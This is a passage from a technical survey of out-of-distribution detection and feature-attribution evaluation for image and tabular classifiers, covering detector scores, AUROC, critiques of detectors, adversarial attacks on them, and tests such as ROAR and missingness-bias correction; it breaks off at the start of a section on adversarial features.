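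$$\text{MSP}(x) = \max_k p_k(x), \qquad E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)},$$

$$M(x) = \min_c \,(z(x) - \mu_c)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (z(x) - \mu_c).$$

A low MSP, a high energy or a large distance suggests an unfamiliar input. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by that amount, so energy keeps information about the overall size of the logits that softmax discards. In the third formula, $\mu_c$ is the average feature list for training class $c$, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much the features vary, separately and together. The distance gives more weight to differences in directions where the training examples vary little.

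The miniature classifier can illustrate all three if its inputs stand in for features. Split its margin into the logits $f_{\text{cat}} = 3 \times \text{ears}$ and $f_{\text{dog}} = 4 \times \text{muzzle} + 0.5 \times \text{green}$. Suppose that training cats average 0.9 for ears, 0.3 for muzzle and 0.4 for green, that dogs average 0.3, 0.8 and 0.4, and that within each class the features vary independently, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The aeroplane has values of 1, 0 and 0, so its squared distance from the cats, the nearer class, is

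$$\frac{(1 - 0.9)^2}{0.1^2} + \frac{(0 - 0.3)^2}{0.2^2} + \frac{(0 - 0.4)^2}{0.3^2} = 1 + 2.25 + 1.78 = 5.03.$$

The table compares it with the earlier cat photograph and with a Scottish Fold that differs from that cat only in its ears value, which is 0.6.

| | Ordinary cat | Aeroplane | Scottish Fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP (low = unfamiliar) | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Energy (high = unfamiliar) | −3.15 | −3.05 | −2.24 |
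| Squared Mahalanobis distance (high = unfamiliar) | 1.06 | 5.03 | 9.06 |

All three scores rank the Scottish Fold as the most unfamiliar, although the aeroplane is the out-of-distribution input. If the features followed bell curves, a distance threshold of 7.81 would accept 95% of cats, but it would also accept the aeroplane and reject the Scottish Fold. These numbers are invented, but both errors occur in real networks.

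### AUROC

The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random OOD input as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one. Suppose three familiar pictures have distances of 1, 2 and 9, and two OOD pictures have distances of 5 and 12. The OOD picture has the larger distance in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower value means the detector tends to rank familiar inputs as more unfamiliar than OOD ones.

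The AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but using a detector requires choosing one. Researchers therefore also report the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. Neither figure depends on how common OOD inputs are. If one input in 1,000 is OOD, a detector with that threshold wrongly flags about 50 familiar inputs for every OOD input that arrives.

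### The case that detectors measure something else

Li and colleagues, who first made their case in a position paper for the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML, argue that these detectors have a fault no better formula can repair. Their argument has four premises:

1. A classifier learns features that separate its training classes. It has no reason to learn what separates those classes from everything else.
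2. The detector works only from these features, or from logits computed from them. If an OOD input produces the same features as a familiar one, no rule can tell them apart.
3. A detector based on logits measures uncertainty about the label. That uncertainty can be high for a familiar input and low for an OOD one.
4. A detector based on features measures distance from the training examples. Which directions should count most depends on the OOD inputs, which the designer does not have.

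They conclude that the detectors measure how uncertain the label is and how far the features are from those seen in training, rather than whether the input came from a different distribution.

*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes a linear model in which the first premise holds exactly. Each input is $x = y\,a + s$, where the label $y$ is +1 or −1, $a$ is the direction that separates the classes and $s$ is variation unrelated to the label. Training penalises large weights. Weights on directions perpendicular to $a$ add to the penalty without improving the classification, so the best solution sets them to zero. If an OOD input differs from a cat only in those directions, the model gives it the same features as the cat. Deep networks may keep unnecessary information, so experiments have to show how far the premise holds for them.

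Li and colleagues trained a small image network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified 95% of new pictures from these classes correctly. When they then showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was only 0.537. The experiment clearly illustrates the first two premises, but the choice of classes favours them, because telling cats from aeroplanes and trucks requires very little knowledge of cats.

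ImageNet is a harder test of the argument because a network needs many more features to separate 1,000 classes. Li and colleagues took four ImageNet networks and trained a linear classifier to separate the features of familiar pictures from those of OOD pictures. They called it an oracle because it learned from OOD examples, which an ordinary detector doesn't have. Even the oracle could not cleanly separate the more difficult OOD collections from the familiar pictures. They treat the remaining error as unavoidable for any feature-based detector, but the test shows a limit only for linear classifiers, and one with a curved boundary might do better.

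A second oracle used OOD examples to choose which feature directions the Mahalanobis detector should keep. This raised the detector's AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. But for one network, the directions that worked best for new ImageNet-style classes made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. This supports the fourth premise, that a useful choice of directions exists but depends on the kind of OOD input.

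The third premise also has good support. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label is defensible and the network is often uncertain. Li and colleagues found an AUROC of only about 0.6 for distinguishing these familiar photographs from pictures of new classes. Networks were as confident about pictures of striped textures as about familiar pictures, so detectors based on logits performed close to chance on them. Across 14 networks and three OOD collections, an MSP threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pictures also accepted 66.5% of OOD ones.

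The language experiment is weaker evidence. A network that judges whether one sentence follows from another accepted as familiar about 95% of examples from SNLI, a different collection. But SNLI has the same task and the same three possible answers, with sentences taken from image captions. This is a covariate shift, and the network may have answered many of the examples correctly.

Some apparent detector failures come from errors in the benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports a benchmark whose "OOD" set included one of the network's training classes. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The correction does not show that detectors work well in general, because the paper also reports a gap between ordinary detectors and an oracle.

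### Proposed remedies

The obvious remedy is to show the network some OOD examples during training. Outlier exposure does this by adding a term to the loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\ell(f(x'), u)\big]$$

Here $u$ gives every class the same probability, so the second term pushes the network's predictions on outliers towards equal probabilities, and $\alpha$ sets the term's weight. Some researchers also train the network so that its confidence on outliers stays low under attack. In Li and colleagues' test, outlier exposure improved the detection of most new classes but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers used in training. It also lowered accuracy by over 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed. Training for low confidence on outliers can also lower the network's confidence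 on unusual images of familiar classes, such as cats.

Adding an "anything else" class has a similar problem. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but had trouble rejecting hamsters and mice.

Ensembles instead train several networks on the same task and use their disagreement to measure epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty about the right weights given limited data. Li and colleagues object that with enough familiar data the weights become certain and the signal disappears, even though OOD inputs still exist. When they trained a final layer to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse as the training data grew. The objection is convincing for a single linear layer but less clear for a whole deep network, because many settings of its weights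 may fit the familiar data equally well and still give different outputs for other inputs.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks with broader training improve detection. On new ImageNet-style classes, the MSP detector accepted 77% of OOD pictures as in-distribution with a standard network, ResNet-50, and 56% with the largest network they tested. Even with the largest network, the linear oracle's AUROC was below 0.95, and the ordinary detectors did worse. Detection also improved sharply in networks whose earlier training had included the larger collection that the OOD pictures came from, so some of the gains reflect prior exposure to the test classes. Combining logits with feature distances helped on textures but not consistently elsewhere.

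Li and colleagues argue that OOD detection depends on the ratio $p(x \mid \text{OOD})/p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the density of the training distribution at an input. Generative models seem better suited to the task because they estimate $p(x)$, but the denominator alone does not determine the ratio. In the paper's example, each input is one number. Familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD values one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that uses a perfect model of the familiar data flags values far from 0 on either side, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Flagging only high values gives 0.92, because values far below 0 are rare in the familiar data but even rarer in the OOD data.

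Density also depends on details the user may not care about. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 of cat. A model that learned the frequency of each breed would typically rate a dog as 100 times more unfamiliar than a cat, even if the user only wanted to detect other animals and objects.

Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, defend the likelihood ratio as a principled method. Li and colleagues want the same quantity, so the remaining difficulty is the numerator, the likelihood of an input under the OOD distribution. Calculating it requires assuming what OOD inputs will look like, and a designer of self-driving cars cannot list every unexpected situation on the road.

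### What defenders can reply

One defence of these detectors is that engineers can identify why they fail and often fix the cause. Mahalanobis distance, for example, works well with some networks and badly with others. Müller and Hein, in *Mahalanobis++*, trace this to large differences in the overall magnitude of the feature lists, which violate the method's assumption that features follow a bell curve. Rescaling every list to the same magnitude largely fixes the problem.

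Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, predict which detectors will suit a network from eight measurements of how tightly its training features cluster by class and how evenly the clusters are spread. They use no OOD data for that network. Detectors based on class averages or decision boundaries tend to do better when the clusters are tight. They learned the relationship between the measurements and detector performance on one network design and applied it to another. The average gap between the best detector on the resulting shortlist and the best one available was 55–80% smaller than the gap for any single fixed choice.

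This weakens the fourth premise, because a designer can make a better choice without seeing the OOD inputs. It does not affect the second premise, because if dogs and cats have the same features, even the best detector on the shortlist will miss the dogs.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* offers a more fundamental reply by changing the goal. It proposes judging a safety monitor by whether it discards wrong predictions, regardless of where the inputs came from. By this standard, uncertainty about the label is relevant evidence, and accepting a cartoon cat that the network labels correctly is a success. The reply is persuasive for covariate shift, but it does not solve the harder half of the problem, because the score still misses wrong predictions such as a dog confidently labelled "cat".

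### How training changes detection

Many people assume that a more accurate classifier also makes a better detector. Li and colleagues found roughly this pattern across 54 networks, at least up to about 75% accuracy on ImageNet, but those networks differed in design as well as in training. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) kept the design and training data fixed and compared 56 versions of ResNet-50, each with a different training recipe, using 21 detectors and eight OOD collections.

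Detection improved with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the original training recipe, then declined slightly. The rank correlation between accuracy and detection, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, was 0.38 below that point and −0.08 above it. Most of the networks below it were adversarially trained, and these had smaller gaps between their logits. The decline is too weak to show that accuracy harms detection, but it shows that raising accuracy through training alone does not guarantee better detection.

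The choice of detector matters more than the average suggests. Some modern training recipes blend pairs of pictures and their labels. Krumpl and colleagues found that these recipes squeeze the features together and narrow the range of the largest logits, so familiar and OOD inputs overlap more. SCALE and ReAct, two detectors that adjust the network's activations before scoring, performed much worse with the more accurate networks, while others hardly changed. A detector's results on networks trained with the original recipe are therefore a poor guide to its results on networks trained differently.

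### Detectors under attack

An attacker can target the detector as well as the classifier's label. They can change a familiar picture so that the detector flags it as OOD, or change an OOD picture so that the detector accepts it as familiar. Both attacks use the same small-step search that produces adversarial examples, but the search follows the detector's score instead of the classification loss.

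In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) tried both attacks on networks trained on small colour photographs in ten classes. The attack that raises the familiarity score, when allowed to change each pixel by up to 8/255, reduced the MSP detector's AUROC to 0.038. The detector then did worse than chance, ranking nearly every altered OOD picture as more familiar than the in-distribution ones.

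Their defence makes 25 copies of the picture with random noise added, scores each copy and takes the median. It also measures how much the scores vary, because they found that scores for OOD pictures tend to be less stable. It adds a bonus for stable scores, but only if the median is already high enough, because an OOD picture can also get consistently low scores. Under the same attack, the defence raised the AUROC from 0.038 to 0.53, which is still close to guessing. With changes limited to 2/255, the AUROC was 0.78 with the defence and 0.58 without it. These attacks followed the gradient of the original score, so an attacker who targeted the smoothed score directly might do better.

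### One score for both problems

Adversarial examples and OOD inputs both lead to unreliable answers, so a single detector for both would be convenient. An early detector of this kind combined Mahalanobis distances from several layers, but it needed examples of the OOD inputs or attacks to learn how to weight the layers.

Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) propose a method based on how the decision develops through the network in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*. At each chosen layer, the method compresses the activity, assigns it to clusters and estimates which classes those clusters usually indicate. It combines these estimates into a map of the decision and compares it with the typical map for the predicted class. If an altered cat picture still produces activity that indicates "cat" in the early layers but "dog" in the last ones,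 its map will look unusual for a dog. Capelli and colleagues tested the method on two network designs and report that it detects OOD inputs, attacks and ordinary misclassifications better than existing methods.

*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) reports less encouraging results from a broader comparison. It tested 15 existing detectors on adversarial versions of ImageNet pictures, using ten attacks and four networks. The average AUROCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.71, and many were close to chance. With ResNet-50, the energy detector scored 0.83 on ordinary OOD pictures but only 0.55 on adversarial ones. Three detectors that rely on the geometry of the features lost 0.26 to 0.28 on average. An attack on the classifier may not change the quantity that a detector measures.

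Gursoy and Mansard therefore combined three signals: an adjusted energy score, an estimate of the smallest change in the features that would overturn the decision, and how much the probabilities change when the picture is flipped or cropped. The combination gives more weight to whichever signal is most unusual for the picture. It had the highest average AUROC on adversarial pictures for all four networks, but this was only between 0.62 and 0.72, so it still ranked roughly three or four pairs in ten the wrong way round. The attacks in this test also targeted only the classifier, and Gursoy and Mansard acknowledge that the detector is not robust against an attacker who knows how it works.

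### Counterfactual distance as a detector

Some detectors use measurements from explanation methods. *Splitting & Integrating* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) looks for OOD inputs through patterns in gradient-based attributions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance* (Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2025) uses counterfactual explanations, on the theory that OOD inputs tend to lie closer to decision boundaries than familiar inputs. Conversely, some methods use detectors to restrict explanations to familiar inputs.

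For each class $y$ other than the predicted one, their method finds a counterfactual $\text{CF}(z, y)$, a nearby list of features that belongs to class $y$. With $C$ classes and $\mu$ as the average of all training features, the score is

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{C - 1} \sum_{y \ne c(x)} \frac{\|\text{CF}(z(x), y) - z(x)\|_2}{\|z(x) - \mu\|_2}.$$

A low score suggests an OOD input. Working with features is faster than searching over pixels, and Stoica and colleagues found that it also better separated familiar inputs from OOD ones.

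The score can miss an unfamiliar input, as the miniature classifier shows. With equal numbers of training cats and dogs, the ordinary cat scores 0.72, the Scottish Fold 0.40 and the aeroplane 0.76, so the aeroplane again looks the most familiar. With two classes and a linear boundary, the distance to the counterfactual is the margin in different units. Before it is divided by the distance from the average, the score therefore measures uncertainty about the label, which is Li and colleagues' objection to detectors based on logits.

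The score works much better with more classes, when it uses distances to many alternatives. On small photographs in 100 classes, its average AUROC was 0.97, compared with 0.83 for the best of eight other detectors. With ten classes it was 0.94, about the same as its closest rival, and it did worse than MSP on pictures of places. Stoica and colleagues suggest that the additional boundaries explain the improvement. Their search may also contribute, because it starts from real training examples of the other classes. Its simpler version uses those examples as the counterfactuals, so the score then reflects closeness to known pictures as well as to a boundary.

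The calculation also supplies pictures that can help explain a warning. Stoica and colleagues trained a network on the handwritten digits 0 to 5 and gave it an 8, which it labelled "3". The method retrieved the nearest 3s and the nearest examples of other digits, and the 8 was closer to a 2 than to any 3. A person could see that none of the pictures matched the 8. Over all the unseen digits, the AUROC was 0.89, but the detector accepted 44% of them at the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar digits.

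Stoica and colleagues have not yet tested whether these pictures help users. The pictures also depend on the same features as the score. In Li and colleagues' network for aeroplanes, cats and trucks, a dog's nearest neighbours would mostly be cats, which could make the wrong label look more reasonable.

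## Explanation methods that test the network on unfamiliar inputs

Many explanation methods run a network on unfamiliar inputs, even if its users only ever show it cats and dogs. LIME, SHAP and deletion tests check whether a cat's ears mattered by running the network on versions of the photograph without the ears. Each method has to replace the ears with a baseline, such as grey, and the resulting image is often unlike anything in the training data.

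### How the methods remove features

If a photograph of a cat is divided into a grid of 16 patches, LIME makes altered copies by covering random patches with grey. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the network's score from which patches are visible, with copies closer to the original counting more in the fit. Each patch's weight in the formula is its attribution.

KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating SHAP values, also fits a linear formula to altered copies, but it weights the copies differently. Sarpong and Commey give the weight of a picture that keeps $k$ of its $d$ patches:

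$$\pi(k) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)}$$

With 16 patches, a picture that keeps only one patch counts 3,432 times as much as a picture that keeps eight. The formula must also match the network's scores exactly for the complete picture and the all-grey one. Some of the most influential pictures are therefore among the least realistic.

*Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (Li and Ting, 2025) describes other versions of SHAP, which fill the gaps with values from other examples. Each value is then ordinary, but the combination may be unusual. In the miniature classifier, for example, a cat's ears can end up above a dog's muzzle.

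A deletion test starts from a finished attribution and checks it. It replaces the highest-ranked patch with the baseline, then the top two, and so on until nothing of the original is left. If $x^{(i)}$ is the picture without its top $i$ patches, the result is

$$\text{Deletion} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} s\big(x^{(i)}\big).$$

A low total is good, because it means that the score fell early. An insertion test runs the other way: it starts with only the baseline and restores the patches, most important first, so a high total is good. (Comprehensiveness and sufficiency each use a single step of such a sequence.)

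Explanation methods that remove words from text also create unfamiliar inputs. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) experimented with a language model by replacing words with the string "UNKWORDS", which ordinary writing does not contain. Deleting the words instead produces broken sentences.

### The ears or the grey squares

Suppose a network's margin in favour of "cat" is 1.8 for a photograph of a cat, and falls to 0.3 when grey squares cover the ears. Part of this fall of 1.5 may come from the strangeness of the squares rather than the loss of the ears, because the network was never trained on cats with grey squares on their heads.

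Imagine that someone also has a photograph of the same cat in the same pose, with its ears flattened out of sight, and that its margin is 1.2. The fall then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{1.8 - 0.3}_{\text{measured fall}} = \underbrace{(1.8 - 1.2)}_{\text{loss of the ears}} + \underbrace{(1.2 - 0.3)}_{\text{grey squares}}$$

In this invented example, the ears account for only 0.6 of the 1.5. The squares could instead have raised the margin, perhaps because their corners looked like pointed ears, and so hidden part of the drop caused by the missing ears. Researchers don't normally have the second photograph. Covering two patches of lawn as a control helps a little, but grey squares may disturb the network less on a lawn than on a face.

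Sridhar and colleagues describe a network that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour visible. An attribution method that relied on the second answer would give the irrelevant parts credit for the diagnosis.

Researchers use the term missingness bias for systematic distortion of this kind. To measure it, they compare how often the network chooses each class before and after randomly removing features. If $p_k$ is the share of original inputs that the network assigns to class $k$, and $q_k$ is the share of altered inputs, then

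$$\text{missingness bias} = \sum_k q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k}.$$

A network that calls 50% of the original scans and 80% of the altered ones healthy has a bias of 0.19. If the two percentages were equal, the bias would be zero.

The measure assumes that removing features at random should not favour any class. This is doubtful for tumours, because even a perfect radiologist would report fewer of them if half of every scan were blacked out. Sridhar and colleagues partly answer this by showing that the shift towards "healthy" persisted when they left the central patches intact, where tumours were most likely to be. The measure can also miss errors that cancel out. If the network wrongly changes ten scans to "healthy" and ten others to "tumour", the share of scans in each class stays the same.

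### Choosing what fills the gap

A better baseline than grey might solve the problem. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to the Baseline* that a good baseline should remove the information in a patch without making the picture too unfamiliar. They compared 11 baselines on ImageNet photographs, including black, random noise, average colours and shuffled pixels.

The information removed was measured by how far the network's logits fell as each baseline replaced more of the picture. Unfamiliarity was measured by the distance between the altered picture and the nearest training example in the network's internal features. None of the 11 baselines did well on both measures, and those that lowered the logits most also moved the pictures furthest from the training data.

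Part of this trade-off may come from the measures. Logits can fall because the picture looks strange, as in the example of the ears, so the first measure may count strangeness as lost information. The second measure depends on the network's own features, so it can miss unfamiliar inputs, just as feature-based OOD detectors can. Still, some conflict seems unavoidable, because removing everything from a photograph makes it atypical.

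The choice of baseline also changes which explanation method wins. Picard and colleagues ranked attribution methods for a ResNet-50 network by their deletion scores, and the order changed a great deal from one baseline to another. The problem arises even in a linear model. Take the miniature classifier's score for "dog", which is 4 × muzzle + 0.5 × green, and a pug on a lawn with values of 0.1 and 1:

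| | Muzzle | Green background |
|---|---|---|
| Weight (the gradient) | 4 | 0.5 |
| Weight × value | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Fall in score when the test sets the feature to zero | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Average change when the test adds noise between 0 and 1 | 2 | 0.25 |

If the test sets features to zero, the background matters more, so a method that multiplies the gradient by the input gets the best deletion score. If the test adds noise, the feature's current value drops out of the calculation and only the weight matters. Picard and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient is then the best method. (Their noise is never negative, so it raises the score here, and strictly the lowest deletion total comes from the gradient's order reversed. The dependence on the baseline remains.)

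Insertion gave much more stable rankings for the same network, but about 80% of its score came from pictures that were far from the training data. Picard and colleagues suggest that methods score well on this test mostly by making the picture look normal again in few steps. If so, the rankings agree because every baseline starts the test from an unfamiliar picture, and their agreement is poor evidence that they are right.

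A generative model could fill the gap with realistic scenery instead. Picard and colleagues object to this, using the example of a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct explanation highlights the snow, so the deletion test removes it, but the generative model fills the gap to match the rest of the picture, which puts snow back. The network's score hardly falls, so the correct explanation fails the test.

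The paper also proposes making a baseline for each network by searching for an image that sets all the features in the last layer before the logits to zero. This baseline balanced the two measures better than the other 11. But the comparison favours it, because the search aims at something very close to what the first measure rewards. The paper also acknowledges that the search may not find the best image.

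### Retraining on the altered pictures

Grey squares may mislead a network that has never seen them, and one remedy is to train a network on pictures that contain them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It uses an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test picture, replaces the top share with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered pictures. A larger fall in the new network's accuracy is supposed to indicate a better attribution method.

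They first replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs to measure the effect of retraining. The original network then classified only 0.5% of the photographs correctly, while a retrained one classified 63.5% correctly. Accuracy on unaltered photographs was 76.7%. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore did not come from lost information.

Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, a modified form of the gradient, all did worse as explanations than pixels chosen at random. Two methods that combine the gradients from several noisy copies of the picture did much better than random. One averages the squares of the gradients, and the other takes their variance.

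These results are harder to apply to the original network, because ROAR measures the accuracy of a different one. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this, but argued that a large fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the removed pixels were informative to the original network. A small fall is more ambiguous. If the original network relied on a cat's ears and the new one can learn to use the whiskers instead, accuracy may hardly fall even though the explanation correctly identified the ears. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore describes ROAR as more of a test of whether an explanation finds the dataset's key features.

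*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new network may also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. A cat-shaped patch of grey, for instance, is still recognisable as a cat.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurring the attribution map improved its ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though a blur uses only the map and so cannot add information about the network. Another kind of smoothing improved the score in 74. A later variant of ROAR, designed to reduce the clues from the gaps left by removed pixels, had the same weakness.

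The reason seems to be that removing pixels according to a blurred map takes out solid blocks, while a sharper map takes out scattered pixels that a network can fill in from their neighbours. Song and colleagues removed a random half of the pixels from each bird photograph in a collection. Retrained networks still classified 71% of the pictures correctly when the missing pixels were scattered, but only 28% when they formed a single rectangle. This may partly explain why the two best methods in Hooker and colleagues' test did well, since they tended to remove whole objects.

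Song and colleagues also proved that a useless explanation can get a better ROAR score than an accurate one. In a simplified version of their example, an input has two independent features, the correct label equals the first, and the network relies on one or the other. An accurate explanation names whichever feature the network uses. A rule that always names the first feature contains no information about the network, but it scores better because a network retrained without that feature can only guess the label.

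The blurring result is less conclusive than this proof, because smoothing can remove noise from a map and make the important regions easier to rank, even though it adds no information. Still, a better ROAR score is not enough to show that one map describes the network better than another.

### The 2025 re-examination

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, blame some of ROAR's strange results on negative attributions. In a handwritten 7, some strokes would also fit a 1, so they may get negative attributions for "7". ROAR removes the pixels with the highest attributions first, which leaves these strokes in place, and the retrained network can learn that they indicate a 7.

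They recommend keeping the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them, in which case a good explanation should preserve accuracy. They also tried retraining only the final layer, to stay closer to the network under examination. The table gives their accuracies on handwritten digits with 90% of the pixels removed. SmoothGrad averages the gradients from several noisy copies of the input.

| Test | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
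|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the top 90%, retrain fully (lower is better) | 78.6% | 88.9% | 89.3% | 97.0% |
| Keep the top 10%, retrain fully (higher is better) | 78.6% | 94.4% | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| Keep the top 10%, retrain the final layer (higher is better) | 32.9% | 59.2% | 74.2% | 96.5% |

Integrated gradients came last in the first test and first in the other two. It also came first in both "keep" tests on two collections of colour photographs, although with full retraining its lead over SmoothGrad on one collection was too small to be meaningful. Retraining only the final layer, on a tenth of the data and for a tenth of the time, made the test about 100 times faster.

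The first two rows also give reason to doubt the new tests. With integrated gradients, a retrained network could identify almost every digit from either the tenth of the pixels ranked highest or the tenth ranked lowest. The attributions explain the class the original network chose, so the positions of the kept pixels may reveal that class whatever the pixels contain. Keeping pixels instead of removing them does not prevent this.

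Cai and colleagues defend their tests mainly by arguing that the results match theory, which predicts that integrated gradients will do best because it uses an explicit baseline. This argument is weak if the tests are meant to find the best method. On SwinT, a different kind of image network, integrated gradients did about as badly as random choice, and Cai and colleagues blamed the method rather than the test.

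Integrated gradients can miss features that affect the output because it only uses gradients along the straight line from a baseline to the input. For example, the function $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ is zero everywhere on the line from a baseline of (0, 0) to an input of (1, 1). The method therefore assigns zero to both features, although setting either one alone back to 0 would raise the output to 1. This may explain why a noisy version of the method, which strays from the straight line, worked better on SwinT.

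### Correcting the output instead

Sridhar and colleagues change even less. Their method, MCal, leaves the whole network as it is and adds a linear correction to the logits:

$$\tilde{z} = Wz + b$$

$z$ is the list of logits for an altered input. The method fits $W$ and $b$ to pairs of original and altered inputs, so that the corrected answer on the altered input matches the network's answer on the original. For the brain scans, which have four classes, $W$ and $b$ contain only 20 numbers in total. Every local optimum of the training problem is also a global optimum, and each run took at most five seconds. LIME or SHAP can then use the corrected outputs in place of the network's uncorrected outputs.

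On one of three collections of medical images, MCal reduced the missingness bias from 0.170 to 0.0088, while filling the gaps with the average colour instead of black reduced it only to 0.097. On one of three sets of tabular data, where the model was a collection of decision trees, MCal reduced the bias from 0.102 to 0.000019, while the model's built-in handling of missing values raised it to 0.213. With MCal, LIME and SHAP also found sets of patches in the brain scans that better preserved the model's confidence. MCal did not reduce the classifiers' accuracy.

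These results come from using a separate correction for each share of missing features, such as 10% or 20%. Using a single correction for all shares usually worked less well than retraining the network.

Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial problem in the network's outputs. Their results support this for the shares of each class, but an explanation depends on the scores for one input. If grey squares lower one cat's margin by 0.1 and another's by 1.7, adding 0.9 to both would correct the average but leave both cats' margins wrong. MCal can do better only if the logits contain some information that distinguishes the two cats.

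A milder form of the objection to retraining also applies here, because the explanation now describes the network together with its correction. The correction changes with the number of missing features, so LIME compares scores from several slightly different models.

### Every input or only realistic ones

These remedies all treat strange inputs as a fault in the measurement. Li and Ting go further and argue that explanations should not use such inputs at all. They count a feature attribution as valid only if the data distribution supports it, which rules out any method that builds its explanation from synthetic inputs. They acknowledge that LIME and the usual versions of SHAP serve a different purpose, which is to describe how the model behaves over the whole input space, but they think few people need that description.

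The two positions give different meanings to "removing" a feature. Let $S$ be the set of features to keep and $X$ a random example from the data:

$$v_{\text{every}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{real}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

The first formula keeps the features in $S$ and fills in the others from random examples, whether or not the combination makes sense. The second averages the score over realistic examples that share the kept features. Sarpong and Commey note that in general the two agree only if the features are independent.

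Suppose a lender's form asks for annual and monthly salary, and the monthly figure is always a twelfth of the annual one. Both figures are scaled so that the average applicant has 0 and the applicant whose score is being explained has 1. The network uses only the annual figure, and its score equals that scaled figure.

| | Fill in from random applicants | Realistic applicants only |
|---|---|---|
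| Score with neither figure kept | 0 | 0 |
| Score with only the annual figure kept | 1 | 1 |
| Score with only the monthly figure kept | 0 | 1 |
| Score with both kept | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of the annual figure | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of the monthly figure | 0 | 0.5 |

The two methods give different results because of the third row. The first method combines this applicant's monthly salary with other people's annual salaries, which average 0. The second considers only applicants with the same monthly salary, who must all have the same annual salary too.

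The first method correctly identifies the figure the network uses. This matters if a clerk mistypes one of the two, because an error in the monthly box doesn't affect the decision. However, the method relies on the network's scores for impossible applicants. This does no harm here, but Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, warn that a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs can make an explanation of its behaviour on real ones misleading. They therefore want explanations to depend only on the model's behaviour on realistic inputs.

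The second method meets that requirement, and it correctly shows that either figure is enough to predict the decision. But it gives half the credit to a number that the network never uses, and it would give the same explanation for a network that used only the monthly figure. It is also hard to apply to photographs. No two share exactly the same patch of fur, so someone has to build another model to estimate what realistic pictures with that patch would look like.

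Retraining leads to the same equal split. If the lender deletes the annual figure and trains a new network, the new network can use the monthly one and be just as accurate. Li and Ting approve of a version of SHAP that retrains the model for every subset of features, although they think it takes too much computation to be practical.

Li and Ting's own method, DFAX, does not use altered inputs. For each feature separately, it compares how common the applicant's value is among people who got the same decision and among people who got a different one. The two salary figures would again receive equal scores. DFAX would also miss features that matter only in combination, if each one alone is equally common in both groups. They point out that the method can run on the correct labels instead of the network's predictions, in which case it explains the data without any network.

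Li and Ting are right that most users care about how a model treats real cases. But the two salary figures always match on a correct application form, so testing the network on such forms cannot show which figure it uses. To find out, someone has to inspect the weights or test the network on an impossible application in which the figures differ.

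## Adversarial examples and the features inside a network

Looking inside a network may also help explain why adversarial examples exist. If an invisible change to a photograph switches the network's label from "dog" to "cat", the label must depend on something in the pixels that people do not notice. That something could be a real pattern in photographs of cats, or a side effect of how the network stores the patterns it has learned.

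### Patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the patterns are real. In their usage, a feature is any number computed from the input. Let the label $y$ be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. A feature $g$ is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does so after the worst allowed change $\delta$:

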